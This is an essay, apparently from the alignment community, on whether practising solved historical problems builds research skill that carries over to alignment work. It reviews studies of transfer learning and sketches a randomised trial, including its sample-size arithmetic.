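If practice can produce a general skill at research, experienced scientists should have it. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) compared four professors who studied memory, six who worked in other areas of psychology, and 30 undergraduates. Every participant had to find out why people remember things better when they spread their practice over time. They received two possible explanations and designed experiments on a computer, which showed them simulated results.

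Both groups of professors considered the two explanations from the first experiment on. Among the undergraduates, 64% of those with higher scores on a school mathematics test mentioned either explanation while designing any of their experiments, compared with 6% of those with lower scores. More than a third of the undergraduates judged at least one of the explanations by opinion alone, although they had just collected data on it. On ten skills that should apply to most sciences, the psychologists from other areas did as well as the memory researchers, and both did far better than the undergraduates.

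This suggests that some research skills carry over to an unfamiliar topic. But the professors had finished their doctorates 13 to 17 years earlier on average, so the result doesn't show what someone could learn in a few afternoons. They may also have become professors because they already thought this way. And the general skills weren't always enough. All the memory researchers worked out that one of the explanations was wrong, but far fewer of the other psychologists did.

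The main limitation for alignment is that, as Schunn and Anderson note, their task didn't have participants develop research questions or propose theories. These are the skills that a retrodiction exercise is meant to train.

An older study they describe comes closer. James Voss and colleagues asked people how they would raise crop production if they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture. Political scientists, even those who specialised in other parts of the world, spent a lot of time working out what the problem was before suggesting solutions. Chemists spent little time on this and performed no differently from undergraduates. Perhaps the chemists could frame problems well in chemistry but didn't know enough about agriculture or politics to do it there. If so, a learner who becomes good at framing questions about probability will still have to learn a lot about AI systems before the skill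 helps with alignment.

### A review of other kinds of training

Arnold commissioned a review of the wider research from the LessWrong user niplav. *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024) concludes that transfer to substantially different problems is difficult but does occur, usually after a lot of training. Niplav spent about 20 hours on the review, looking at 50 papers and reading ten of them, so it is a useful guide to the literature but not a systematic summary.

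In a 1986 controlled trial of 895 Venezuelan schoolchildren, some took a course on thinking and decision-making four days a week for a year, and the rest took other lessons. Those who took the course scored 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations higher on two tests of general ability, and 0.11 higher on a third. In another 1986 study, researchers taught 347 people the law of large numbers. Those who worked through examples of when it applies did better on new problems than those who only read a description, by an amount that niplav estimates at 0.55 standard deviations. That skill is much narrower than framing, and the researchers told people exactly which principle to use.

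The most relevant method in the review encourages learners to make mistakes and think about them. A meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning to program or use software found that this improved their performance by 0.44 standard deviations compared with training that tried to prevent mistakes. The advantage was 0.80 on tasks that required adapting what they had learned to a new situation. The benefit appeared only when people could clearly tell they had made a mistake. A retrodiction exercise meets this condition because it has an answer key. But the people in these studies went on to use the same software or programming language, a much smaller step than from telegraph lines to AI.

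The review also found almost no research on whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. It quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's warning that judging their chances accurately at the card table doesn't make bridge players good at forecasting politics. This is a reason to doubt that recording probabilities on physics puzzles would make someone's confidence more accurate in alignment research.

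Given these studies, a short course seems unlikely to improve framing in general, though a small or narrow benefit seems plausible. A larger or broader benefit is still possible, because none of the studies tested framing directly.

### Designing a trial

Arnold has sketched a trial in which a large group would work on difficult problems from several very different fields, in random order over a few months. Each problem would take between a couple of hours and a couple of days. If the training works, people who meet a given problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. A control group wouldn't take part in the programme.

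Random order is an efficient design, since every participant provides useful data at each stage. But participants might do better later because they are used to the format, or because someone who had already solved the problem talked to them about it. Comparison with the control group can't separate the effect of attempting problems from the effect of spending months on an interesting course.

A trial of the retrodiction exercise could avoid the last problem by randomly assigning people to three groups, each with the same number of hours:

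- The first group attempts four historical cases and sees each resolution afterwards.
- The second group reads about the same four cases, including the resolutions, and discusses them.
- The third group works on open problems in alignment, with comments from an experienced researcher.

Comparing the first two groups shows whether the attempt adds anything to knowing the history, and comparing the first with the third shows whether solved cases are better practice than actual research. Without the third group, an organiser could find that the exercise works and still be wasting participants' time if they would have learned more by doing research.

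Everyone would then attempt a disguised case that nobody had practised on. Judges would compare the attempts in pairs without knowing which group each one came from. As in an ordinary exercise, the organisers would ask participants before the reveal whether they had seen the case before. They would decide in advance how to treat people who recognised it. They should also count people who drop out as members of their original groups, as far as possible. Otherwise, if the learners who hate failing leave the first group, the exercise will look better than it is.

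Schunn and Dunbar's experiment suggests using two test cases. One should depend on an idea from the practice cases, such as asking what would happen if we intervened. The other should share no central idea with the practice cases. If the first group does better only on the first test case, the course has taught some useful concepts. If the group does better on both, the course may have taught framing.

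### How many people it would take

A common rule gives the number of people needed in each of two groups. If *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations, then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98 people per group.

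| True effect (standard deviations) | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 294 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 132 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 75 |

An effect of 0.4 is an optimistic assumption. It is slightly more than the average benefit found in studies of trying a problem before the lesson, and those studies mostly tested students on the topic they had just learned. The effect on an unrelated case could easily be half as large, and the trial would then need four times as many people.

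Alignment courses are far too small for such a trial. A trial with 294 people would need 19 cohorts the size of Iliad's. If AFFINE split its thirty participants into two groups of 15, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The measured difference would have to reach about 0.72 standard deviations to be significant, nearly twice the true effect, so a significant result would exaggerate the benefit.

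The basic figure of 98 people per group changes with the trial's design and marking. If everyone also attempts a case before the training, the organisers can adjust for how good people were to begin with. This reduces the figure from 98 to 74 when scores on the two cases have a correlation of 0.5. Unreliable marking increases it. With a reliability of 0.8, each group needs 98 / 0.8, or about 123 people. Testing two comparisons instead of one calls for a stricter significance threshold, and using 2.5% for each raises the basic figure from 98 to 119.

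Marking would also take a lot of time. If each attempt needs ten comparisons and each comparison takes three minutes, judging one test case for 294 people would take 147 hours.

Several programmes could use the same materials, assign people at random within each cohort, and pool their results. Or the organisers could begin with university students in mathematics and science, who are much easier to recruit in large numbers. If the exercise did not help the students, giving it to alignment researchers would be harder to justify. A positive result would be more difficult to apply to researchers, who have more practice at this kind of thinking and may have less to gain.

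### Testing on problems that are still open

Arnold's second critic expects practice on solved problems to help with other solved problems, so a better score on a disguised historical case would not answer that criticism. The trial also needs to measure how people do on open problems.

Participants could each write two pages on an open question in alignment, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal, and researchers could judge these without knowing who had which training. The judges should come from groups that disagree, because a panel from a single group may reward the framing it already prefers. Even then, the scores would only measure what researchers today find promising, and similar judges might have given Church's definition a low score in 1934, when Gödel rejected it.

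Recent, unpublished results would provide a firmer test. If a mathematician or scientist had just cleared up a confusion in their field but not yet published the answer, participants could work on the question as it stood a month earlier. They couldn't have learned the answer from a textbook or a chatbot, and the markers would still have an answer key. The organisers would need several researchers willing to delay publication or share results early, and some of the new answers might turn out to be wrong.

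The organisers could also keep everyone's two pages. If the field settles one of the questions ten years later, markers can check who had started in the right direction. This would be the most direct test of whether the skill carries over, but it is far too slow to help anyone deciding what to teach next year.
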